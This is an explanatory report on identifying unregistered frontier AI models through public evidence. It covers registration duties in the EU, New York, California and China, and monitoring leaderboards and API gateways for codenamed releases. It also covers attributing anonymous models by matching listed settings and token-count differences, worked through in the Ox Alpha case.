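# Finding Unregistered Frontier AI Models from Public Evidence

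## What counts as an unregistered frontier model

An unregistered frontier model is a highly capable, general-purpose AI model whose developer was legally required to notify a public authority but did not. The European Union's notification requirement has applied since August 2025, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Such requirements depend on developers coming forward, and an authority that receives no filing has no obvious way of knowing that one was due.

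Some of the evidence that could fill this gap is public, including traces of models in product listings, research papers, job adverts and company accounts. Investigators use the term "open-source intelligence", which is unrelated to open-source software, for conclusions drawn from information that anyone may lawfully obtain. Much of the evidence about AI models comes through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. Developers commonly sell API access, so an outsider can question a model at length without having a copy of it.

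"Frontier model" has an everyday meaning and a slightly different legal one. The everyday meaning is relative. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, applies the term to general-purpose models that equal or surpass today's most advanced ones, and notes that this benchmark moves. Legislators wanted a measure that companies could calculate in advance, so they mostly chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a little under four months.

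A fixed threshold does not rise as the best models improve, so a model can count as a frontier model in law while lagging well behind them. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

### Who must file, and when

In the EU the duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that places a model on the European market under its own name. The EU's AI Act classes a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Experts and EU governments have pressed for a newer threshold because this one reflects the technology of 2023, but as of April the European Commission had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi. The same threshold appears in the European Commission's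 *Article 51*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026 that was still online in late November. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, so anyone assessing a particular model should check the current figure.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will. A company that plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows this before the run starts, so the two weeks can begin before training does. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission likewise tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A provider may argue that its model is harmless despite the compute, but it must send that argument with the notification. The Commission may also designate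 a model that nobody notified.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), treats this exclusion as a loophole that could exempt a model never meant for release.

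A provider that missed the deadline risked little for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

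New York registers developers but not their individual models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a guide to the amendments by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew the statement every two years or when ownership changes. The department can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, and will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

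The statement covers the company's trading names, addresses and contact points. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another firm's alert, adds that it also covers anyone who holds 5% or more of a privately held developer. The statement does not list models, so a developer already on the list could train several more frontier models without changing its statement. A start-up with modest revenue could pass 10^26 FLOP and would not have to file a statement, although it would still have to publish a report when it deployed the model.

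Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had made the general case for this design a year earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), arguing that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach changes the investigator's task, because New York's register may be missing a company rather than a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the same compute and revenue thresholds and is already in effect. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that SB 53 requires no disclosure statement. A developer must instead publish a transparency report on its own website by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anyone can check online whether those documents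 exist. 虎嗅网 notes that retraining counts towards the compute total in California, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages.

China's rules depend on the service offered to the public, not on compute. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of services that have filed. The measures do not apply to models, however large, that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

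The United States has no federal registration duty, but Executive Order 14409 creates something similar. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

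In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had set out the evidence in his earlier Center for American Progress article. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. These events are good evidence of pressure, which a developer would be rash to ignore. But pressure does not create a legal duty to file, so a developer that stayed outside the framework would not have missed a required filing.

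An outsider would also struggle to tell which models the framework covers. The White House finalised it in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the benchmarks classified but publish a compute or capability screen.

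### Unannounced, undisclosed, unregistered, unlawful

Discussions of hidden models tend to confuse four conditions. A model is unannounced when its developer has not presented it to the public. It is undisclosed when the public does not know that it exists or does not know who made it. It is unregistered only when a registration duty applies and the required filing is missing. "Unlawful" is broader and covers any breach of law connected with the model, whether or not the required filings have been made.

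Suppose a company decides in January to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it in Europe. It notifies the Commission within two weeks, trains the model until May, puts it on a public testing site under a codename in June and launches it in July. The model is undisclosed until the launch, first because the public doesn't know it exists and then because the public doesn't know who made it, but it is never unregistered. Now suppose a rival holds a press conference to launch a model trained with the same amount of compute, but never notifies the Commission. The rival's model is disclosed but unregistered.

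The other combinations occur too. A developer may announce a model months before releasing it. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. A developer that has filed everything required may still break New York's law by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If a model falls below every threshold, its developer doesn't have to file, so a missing filing isn't evidence of a violation.

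The o3 example comes from *Under the Radar*, a think-tank paper from the America First Policy Institute. *Under the Radar* uses "undisclosed" in a narrower sense, for models that only a company's own staff can use. "Internal-only" is a better name for those models, because thousands of people may be using a model under a codename while its developer is undisclosed.

To show that a model is unregistered, an investigator has to identify the model and its maker, establish that a registration duty applies, and establish that the authority has no filing. Public evidence can often identify the maker and can support an estimate of the compute, but confirming that there is no filing depends on the authority's records. In the EU, providers notify the Commission, and Article 52 does not require anyone to publish the notification. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject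 to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. A model's absence from that list would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but not proof that the provider failed to notify the Commission.

Asking the Commission directly may not help. After its 11 September 2026 press briefing on incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In August it had confirmed sending its first requests for information, but it did not publish the full list of more than 30 recipients, 虎嗅网 reports.

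Usually, an outsider can show that a model is undisclosed and probably large enough to fall under a duty, but only the regulator can check whether it is on the register. New York, China and California are partial exceptions. From 2027, anyone will be able to look for a developer's name on New York's list, though the list won't identify particular models. China's lists allow a similar check on public services. California comes closest to letting outsiders do the full check, because developers there must publish reports, and a missing report is itself public evidence.

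Another reason to keep "undisclosed" and "unregistered" apart is that undisclosed models appear to be common. The America First Policy Institute describes internal-only models as universal among AI companies, which need weeks or months to prepare a new model for customers. If every leading developer has undisclosed models at any given time, including developers that have filed everything, then finding one hardly raises the probability that its developer has skipped a filing.

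### Five situations

What an outsider can see depends a good deal on where the model is and who can use it.

The least secretive case is a model sold openly under its developer's name, where the only hidden fact is that the developer never filed the required notification. This could easily happen by accident. A provider might underestimate its training compute, or a company based outside Europe might not realise that selling to European customers brings it under the Act. With so many models due to pass 10^25 FLOP, such oversights seem likelier than elaborate concealment. In these cases, the investigator's main task is to estimate training compute.

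In an anonymous release, the developer offers a model to the public under a codename and withholds its own name. People in the field often call these stealth models. The developer may have notified the regulator under the model's real name, in which case only the public doesn't know who made it. For models above 10^26 FLOP, New York and California require a transparency report that gives the public a way to contact the developer, which is hard to reconcile with anonymity. The developer might argue that a trial under a codename is not yet a deployment.

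A model can also reach the public inside a product under another name, such as a coding assistant with its own brand. The investigator then has to find out whether the company behind the product trained the model or uses another developer's. This determines who must file, because companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A suspicious product may contain a well-known model whose developer has already filed.

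An internal-only model is one that only its developer's staff can use, and it appears in no catalogue. The authorities may still know about it, because the RAISE Act will require large developers to send the state confidential summaries every three months of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The organisers of a covert project hide the effort itself. Safe Superintelligence, the company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into it. But the company's existence and goal are public, so any large model it has trained is internal-only rather than covert. A covert project would have no public name or would present itself as something else, so an investigator would have to find the organisation before looking for the model.

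The table shows which public signals can reach each situation.

| Situation | Leaderboards and API platforms | Questioning the model | Papers, published results and leaks | Hiring and funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold openly but not filed | Yes, under its own name | Possible, but its identity is rarely in doubt | Yes; useful for estimating training compute | Some help in estimating the developer's resources |
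| Anonymous release | Yes, under a codename | Yes; the main route to the developer | Sometimes, when a leak or a later paper links the codename to a name | Weak |
| Inside a product under another name | Seldom | Yes, if the product passes questions through with little alteration | Sometimes | Can suggest whether the company trains its own models |
| Internal-only model | No, unless the developer tests it in public | No | Yes; the main route | Can show that a developer is able to train one, seldom that it has |
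| Covert project | No | No | Only through a leak or a slip | Possibly the only early sign, and easy to misread |

A single model can fit several of these rows over time. It may start out as internal-only, spend a few weeks on a public leaderboard under a codename, and then go on sale under its real name. An investigator who misses it at one stage may still find it at the next, and later evidence can show that a filing was due months earlier.

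## Watching leaderboards and API platforms for anonymous models

Anonymous releases appear mainly on leaderboards, where users compare models' answers, and on gateways, which give access to many developers' models through a single API. Watching both takes little more than a daily script.

### How a leaderboard and a gateway work

The best-known leaderboard is Arena. It began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the university research collaboration LMSYS, and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals both names immediately after the vote. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength β_i and puts the probability that users prefer model i to model j at 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)). Beating a strong opponent therefore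 raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one.

Developers can also enter unreleased models. Under the site's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena gives the model a unique anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it sooner, shares the result privately with the developer and then removes the model. The public leaderboard includes only models available to everyone. An investigator is therefore looking for names that appear after a vote but not on any public list.

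OpenRouter is a gateway that takes programmers' requests in a standard format and forwards them to the companies that run the chosen models. Its public catalogue gives each model's price, context window (how much text the model can take in at once) and usually its developer. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), companies can offer models free for a limited time and ask OpenRouter to withhold their names from users. In return, they may receive the users' prompts and the models' answers, and some train on them. The only entry in November 2026 on *Stealth*, OpenRouter's catalogue page for these models, was Crouton Alpha, a "lightweight" model listed on 3 November.

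Developers release models anonymously for several reasons. Users judge a codenamed model without knowing the brand, and a developer with several candidate versions can see which one they prefer. The mystery is also good publicity. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, describes anonymous launches as a way for Chinese companies to reach developers abroad who have heard of their models but never tried them.

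The practice became widely known in late April 2024, when a strong model named gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena and no developer claimed it. On 30 April Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the LMSYS policy that let developers test unreleased models there anonymously. OpenAI launched GPT-4o two weeks later, and one of its researchers said the company had been testing a version on the site as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

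### Keeping a record of the catalogues

The basic method is to save a dated copy of each platform's catalogue and compare it with the previous copy. OpenRouter publishes its whole catalogue in a form that programs can read. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) found 422 models in the copy it saved on 23 August 2026.

Daily copies of a platform's catalogue are much safer than weekly ones because anonymous releases can be short. Ox Alpha, a coding model, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August, and OpenRouter told users that free access would end on 24 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). An investigator who saves the catalogue weekly has a three-in-seven chance of missing a four-day listing. Watching more than one platform also helps, since the coding tool OpenCode offered Ox Alpha from 20 August too, and for longer. The Chinese developer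 Zhipu claimed the model on 26 August, after outsiders had used its settings and token counts to trace it to the company's GLM family.

The copy should include every field in the listing, because developers change settings between a preview and the launch. Polaris Alpha's listing gave a context window of 262,144 tokens, but OpenAI launched the model as GPT-5.1 with 400,000. Xi had this problem when he compared seven old anonymous listings with the models they turned out to be. He got an exact match for only one when he used the current catalogue, but for five when he used the specifications from each model's launch.

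New entries without a named developer go on a watch list. Entries that vanish need a second look, because some of the models are now listed under their real names. Once a model's identity is revealed, OpenRouter adds a note to the old entry, such as the one that identifies Space Bunny Alpha as MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Developers' launch announcements are also worth searching for phrases like "early anonymous version", which Xiaomi used to describe Hunter Alpha. If an entry disappears and neither the platform nor any developer explains it, a saved copy of the entry may be the only good record that the model existed.

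An investigator can search the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for catalogue pages from before monitoring began. The archive's coverage is patchy, so a missing page is weak evidence that a model was never listed. Xi found no archived specification for Sonoma Sky Alpha, and at first believed that Pony Alpha had never had its own page, but a more systematic search found one.

Questioning the model has two consequences that reading a catalogue doesn't. The developer may see the questions, although OpenRouter replaces the user's identity with a hashed identifier. The investigator also accepts the programme's terms, which prohibit reverse engineering to obtain source code, sending excessive volumes of requests and publishing "confidential technical information" about the model's performance. Anyone who plans to publish measurements should read those terms first.

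### Sampling battles

Arena has no public catalogue of codenames, so an investigator has to take part in battles and write down the names that appear. Arena releases some voting data, but it seems to remove battles with unreleased models first. The investigator then crosses off names that are on the leaderboard or on Arena's list of retired models, and the remaining names are candidates. Arena's rules require at least one publicly available model in every battle, so each battle reveals at most one codename.

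The number of battles needed depends on how often the site shows the model. If a model appears in one battle in a hundred, the probability of missing it in n battles is 0.99^n, or 22% for 150 battles and about 1% for 450. If it appears in one in a thousand, the probability of missing it is still 12% after 2,100 battles.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest published search of this kind for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study because the site seemed to be showing one of those models too rarely. Their script collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It sent the models the question "Who are you?", sometimes with a request to give only the name and the trainer, then sent a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The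 identity question also protected the leaderboard, because the site discards votes from battles where a model reveals its identity.

Singh and colleagues assigned 64 private models to ten providers, mostly based on the models' own answers. They could not identify another 14, including kiwi, maxwell and pineapple. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, while Google had ten. In a smaller search of about 500 battles on the image-understanding leaderboard, they found 16 more from Meta. Watching only the main leaderboard would therefore have missed over a third of the Meta variants they found.

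The researchers named a provider for 64 of 78 models, or 82%. This figure counts every model that received an answer, right or wrong, so it does not measure accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require knowing the true developer of every model, which outsiders did not know except for the variants that Cohere had submitted itself. A model's statements about itself are unreliable. In this study, several entries identified themselves as OpenAI or Google models but were LMArena's own routers, programs that pass each prompt to another company's model. Singh and colleagues classified them correctly only because they recognised the names from LMArena's published research.

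The 82% also leaves out models the script never encountered. Google's enigma identified itself 220 times, but several of Meta's codenamed models did so only once or twice. With several names this rare, the sample probably missed others.

The number of codenames also doesn't show how many models were trained separately. Developers often finish a model in several slightly different ways before choosing one, so Meta's 27 variants could have come from a handful of training runs. For a registration duty based on training compute, the number of runs matters far more than the number of codenames.

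### The organisers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the charge that the site had an unstated policy favouring large developers. The organisers said their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. They also disputed how much private testing raises a developer's score. They put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to nothing as votes accumulate.

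The study remains just as useful for finding models. The organisers listed the claims they thought were false and did not include the count of Meta's variants. Their point about the public policy is fair, but they also promised to say explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the old wording was not clear enough.

Arena has since made that change. It also publishes a list of retired models, which makes it easier to tell a codename from an old public model. But Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish the score of every private variant and to limit how many a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena still limits the number only by its own capacity, and it gives the results only to the developer, so a codename can be tested and withdrawn without appearing on the leaderboard.

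Even when a developer later confirms that a codenamed model was its own, the model it sells may not be the one that people tested. Willison's *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”* quotes an April 2025 statement by Arena's organisers that Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena now requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical before it puts an early release on the leaderboard, but it does not require this for ordinary codenamed tests.

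### How many anonymous releases there have been

Xi counted 20 anonymous releases from nine vendors on three distribution channels in 2025 and 2026, using platform records and archived pages. The total is best read as a minimum, since he could count only releases that had left a record. It also excludes two models that appeared on OpenRouter after he had finished, Union Alpha on 16 September and Crouton Alpha in November.

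Ten of the 20 have both a surviving launch-time specification and a known identity.

| Codename | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha, Optimus Alpha | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI |
| Polaris Alpha | GPT-5.1 | OpenAI |
| Sonoma Dusk Alpha | Grok 4 Fast | xAI |
| Sherlock Think Alpha | Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI |
| Andromeda Alpha | Nemotron Nano 2 VL | Nvidia |
| Bert-Nebulon Alpha | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral |
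| Pony Alpha | GLM-5 | Zhipu |
| Hunter Alpha | MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi |
| Healer Alpha | MiMo-V2-Omni | Xiaomi |

Xi chose these ten because he could verify them, so they can't show how often developers eventually come forward. Some models stay anonymous for a long time. Big Pickle appeared on OpenCode's model service in November 2025 and was still anonymous in late August 2026, more than nine months later.

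Public guesses about who made an anonymous model can be badly wrong. When Union Alpha appeared, users suspected it came from OpenAI or belonged to the GLM family, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra*. OpenRouter later identified the model as Pareto, from a developer named Unbiased.

### What this kind of monitoring misses

Monitoring finds only the models that developers choose to make public. It misses models that are kept internal or shown only to selected customers under a confidentiality agreement. A company avoiding registration has an obvious reason to stay off public testing sites. An empty watch list is therefore very weak evidence that no unregistered model exists.

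A smaller gap is that a model may appear on a specialised leaderboard that nobody is watching. HappyHorse, for example, went straight to a leaderboard for video models and reached first place before Alibaba claimed it, 极客公园 reported. Another is that the company behind an anonymous listing may not be the developer, because OpenRouter accepts models that a provider has licensed from someone else.

### Why most sightings are ordinary tests

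Most codenames an investigator finds will belong to products awaiting launch. All ten models in the table later had public names. Arena and OpenRouter run these tests openly, under published rules, and the developer may already have notified the regulator. Many of the models may also be too small for a duty to apply. A codename doesn't indicate a model's size. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* reported a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for Hunter Alpha, while OpenRouter describes Crouton Alpha as lightweight. A high leaderboard score wouldn't show whether a duty applies either, because it doesn't measure training compute.

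A sighting is still useful because it gives the investigator a date. If the model had already passed the EU's threshold when it appeared, its developer's two weeks to notify the Commission had begun by then, regardless of the later launch date. The platform may also be able to give a regulator information it withholds from users. OpenRouter deals directly with the companies in its stealth programme, so it should know which company supplied the model, even if a different company trained it.

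## Identifying a model family from its settings and token counts

An investigator who has found a model's codename still needs to identify its developer, who has the duty to file. Asking the model rarely helps. Users tried about 300 times to make Ox Alpha name its maker and, according to Xi, never got a credible answer. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* gives one reason: the research firm CTGT found that Ox Alpha had a hidden instruction not to reveal its origin.

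Developers find it harder to hide traces in the service that delivers the model. A platform publishes the model's settings so that programmers can use the model, and it usually reports each request's token count because it normally charges by the token. Xi, an independent researcher in Beijing, based a four-stage protocol on these two kinds of evidence.

The investigator first recovers the settings the model had at launch, then searches the platform's catalogue for models with the same settings to produce a short list of candidates. The investigator then sends identical texts to the anonymous model and to each candidate, and compares the token counts. Last, the investigator checks behaviour, such as whether the model accepts images. Xi gives these checks the least weight. If the evidence is too thin, the correct result is "cannot attribute". The audit takes roughly a hundred requests and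 costs a few cents at most.

### Matching the settings

The useful settings are the context window, the maximum answer length, the accepted input types, the reasoning controls and the parameters a programmer can set. They all belong to the service, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. Between preview and launch, Ox Alpha's context window grew from 1,048,576 to 1,310,720 tokens, and Polaris Alpha's also grew. The protocol starts from dated copies because of changes like these.

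Xi first filters the catalogue by context window and maximum answer length. If the input types don't match, he records the mismatch but keeps the candidate, because a listing may not yet include everything the model can do.

Matching settings are modest evidence by themselves, because developers tend to choose the same few sizes, often powers of two such as Ox Alpha's 1,048,576 (2^20).

### Why the difference in token counts should stay the same

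Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. One user testing Ox Alpha on OpenRouter compared ten models. A text made of numbers came to 98 tokens for a DeepSeek model and 29 for both Ox Alpha and Zhipu's GLM.

Raw token counts are misleading because services add hidden text to the user's message. This can be a short marker or a long system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's question. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked several models for today's date. GPT-4o's service billed 12 tokens for the question, and Grok 4.7's billed 1,247.

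Comparing differences removes the hidden text. Let T(u) be the number of tokens a tokenizer makes of text u, and let h_A be the number of hidden tokens that service A adds. The service then reports

n_A(u) = h_A + T(u).

If service B has the same tokenizer and adds h_B hidden tokens, it reports n_B(u) = h_B + T(u). Subtracting one from the other gives

n_A(u) − n_B(u) = h_A − h_B.

T(u) has cancelled out, so the difference is the same whether the text is one word or a whole page. If service B has a different tokenizer, T′, the difference becomes

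(h_A − h_B) + (T(u) − T′(u)),

and the second bracket generally changes from one text to the next.

An investigator can also work with a single service by subtracting the token counts for two texts sent to it. This leaves T(u) − T(v), which the investigator can compare with the output of published tokenizers run on an ordinary computer. Two days after Pony Alpha's listing appeared, the blogger davedean did this with 17 short strings (*Identifying Pony Alpha*, 2026). The tokenizer of Zhipu's older GLM-4 agreed with Pony Alpha on 16 of them, while those of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama agreed on 10 or 11. The blogger concluded that Pony Alpha was probably the forthcoming GLM-5, which proved correct.

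### What a changing difference means

The derivation assumes that the hidden text never changes, that the service reports its counts accurately, and that no token spans the boundary between the hidden text and the user's text. The investigator has to check these assumptions first. If they hold, a changing difference rules out a shared tokenizer.

Services often add hidden text to requests, and the amount can vary. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the token counts reported by 75 services on OpenRouter with the counts that each model's official message format should produce. The counts differed in 44% of cases. Nine services had a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens, and at least one reported different counts for identical requests. Parikh found a service that added 19 tokens to a plain message but only one when he supplied his own system prompt. The investigator therefore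 has to keep the form of the request the same throughout the test, and should send each text more than once.

Even with stable counts, two models from the same family can fail the test. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) sent 30 texts to pairs of models and counted how many texts showed the most common difference in token count. He set a pass mark using six related and six unrelated pairs, and it separated them perfectly. He then tried it on 12 new pairs, but rate limits, missing token counts and account restrictions made half of them unusable. Both of the remaining unrelated pairs correctly failed the test, but so did two of the four related pairs. Those two were pairs of Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4 models, and they may have failed because the developers had changed the tokenizer or the message format between versions.

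Xi's rule is stricter than Chen's because it requires the difference to be exactly the same on every text. Only three of the six related pairs in Chen's first group would have passed it. Pony Alpha would also have failed against the GLM-4 tokenizer, because of a single string of three emoji. So a difference that varies between texts is good evidence against a shared tokenizer but much weaker evidence against a shared developer.

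### Why a constant difference is not proof

Different tokenizers can give the same count, or counts that differ by a fixed amount, on the texts an investigator chooses. Six of the blogger's 17 strings had the same count under all four published tokenizers, so they could not help distinguish the candidates. Among Chen's unrelated pairs, the most common difference in token count occurred in between 27% and 53% of the texts. Parikh's billed token counts for GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, which come from rival companies, differed by exactly 1,235 on every message he sent.

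Testing more texts makes a coincidental match less likely. If an unrelated model had a one-in-two chance of fitting the pattern on each text, and the texts were independent, it would pass a test of three texts one time in eight and a test of 20 about once in a million. The real risk is higher because the texts aren't independent: many tokenizers treat common words alike. Xi therefore makes no claim about the exact odds and requires a mixture of short and long texts, with at least one long text in Chinese and one in English.

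Longer tests don't help when two developers share a tokenizer. A company that adapts another developer's published model usually keeps that model's tokenizer, so the test points to the original developer. Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.2 before Ox Alpha appeared. A perfect match with GLM therefore didn't rule out the possibility that somebody else had built on Zhipu's work.

### Ox Alpha

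After Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026, users quickly came to suspect two developers, Xiaomi and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Xiaomi had developed Hunter Alpha, and some users thought a tokenizer oddity made Ox Alpha resemble Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 earlier that month.

Xi worked from OpenRouter's catalogue of 23 August. Of its 422 entries, 48 had Ox Alpha's context window. Six of these also had Ox Alpha's maximum answer length of 131,072 tokens. Three of the six always reasoned before answering and did so at maximum effort by default. Only one of the three also accepted text, images and video.

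The last cut, from three entries to one, tells us little because the remaining entry was probably Ox Alpha's own listing. The other two were GLM-5.3, which did not accept images or video, and "glm-latest", which seems to be a shortcut to the newest GLM model. The group of three was the useful result, because the only other models in it were Zhipu's. Xi's protocol allows for this problem by using the longer list of six in the token test.

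Ox Alpha's parameters on OpenRouter were another clue. They were almost the same as the unusually restricted set that GLM-5.3 had switched to two days before Ox Alpha appeared. Earlier GLM models didn't have this set.

Xi then compared Ox Alpha's token counts with those of two GLM models and six models from other families. Three of those six looked like matches on short questions, but Xi ruled them out using longer texts.

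| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short texts | Difference on all texts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

Step 3.7 Flash had the same 75-token difference as the real family on the short texts but not on the long ones, which were only about 120 tokens each. Kimi K3 is a more doubtful example, since it counted as a false match only because Xi allowed a spread of two tokens on the short texts.

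In a separate run of 16 texts, Ox Alpha's token count differed from GLM's by 75 on 15 texts. On the remaining text, Ox Alpha's service reported 105 tokens the first time and 20 the second, while the candidates' counts stayed at 30. Only the first reading fits a 75-token difference. Xi discarded this text under a rule that excludes any text on which the anonymous model's count varies. The rule is reasonable because it doesn't depend on which candidate benefits, but an investigator should still publish the discarded readings.

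The behavioural checks also favoured Zhipu. Ox Alpha rejected audio, which Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5 accepts. 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* reports that Ben Davis, a developer who tested the model independently, thought video was the strongest evidence. He sent four test videos to Ox Alpha and to GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Zhipu model, and both models used exactly the same number of tokens for each video. Other candidates, including MiMo, handled the videos differently.

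Because GLM's weights are open, another company could have adapted GLM-5.2 to make Ox Alpha, but error messages suggest that Zhipu was operating the service. The Next Web reports that Ox Alpha returned the same error message about incorrect role information as the GLM models that Zhipu hosts. 张 adds in *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上* that they also shared an error code, 1210. Such messages come from the software that runs a model, so a company that had only adapted GLM-5.2 would have had less reason to return them.

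The only misleading check was asking the model about recent events. Its answers suggested an earlier knowledge cutoff and led other investigators towards the original GLM-5. Xi later ranked this kind of evidence below settings and token counts.

On 23 August, Xi's measurements pointed to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line. Zhipu confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own and released it as GLM-5.3-Flash. Its post, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes the model as "previously previewed as Ox Alpha".

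The next day, Xi repeated four of his texts on the public model, both through OpenRouter and directly from Zhipu. A short English question had used 102 tokens on Ox Alpha and used 27 on the public model. A long English text had used 197 and used 122 on the public model. Ox Alpha's count was 75 tokens higher in both cases, and also for the Chinese texts, so the extra tokens may well have been the hidden instruction that CTGT found. The public model, unlike Ox Alpha, readily identified itself as Z.ai's GLM.

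Xi calls this a blind test, and it was blind in the sense that Zhipu had not yet confirmed anything, but the likely answer was already circulating. Davis had declared himself "99% certain" on 21 August, after finding the same 75-token difference from GLM-5.3 on 25 texts. Xi also did not publish a prediction on 23 August. His evidence for that date is a set of measurement files he kept himself, and he now recommends that investigators publish a cryptographic digest of their conclusion before the developer comes forward. The agreement between Davis and Xi makes the measurement more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how often an investigator with no initial suspect would identify the right developer.

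### The check on ten earlier releases

Xi also compared the settings in the launch listings of his ten verifiable releases, from Quasar Alpha to Healer Alpha, with the official specifications of the models behind them. He mainly compared context windows. Seven releases matched exactly. Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha nearly matched, with context windows of 1,048,576 tokens against 1,047,576 for GPT-4.1. Polaris Alpha was only a partial match because of its enlarged window. No listing pointed to the wrong vendor.

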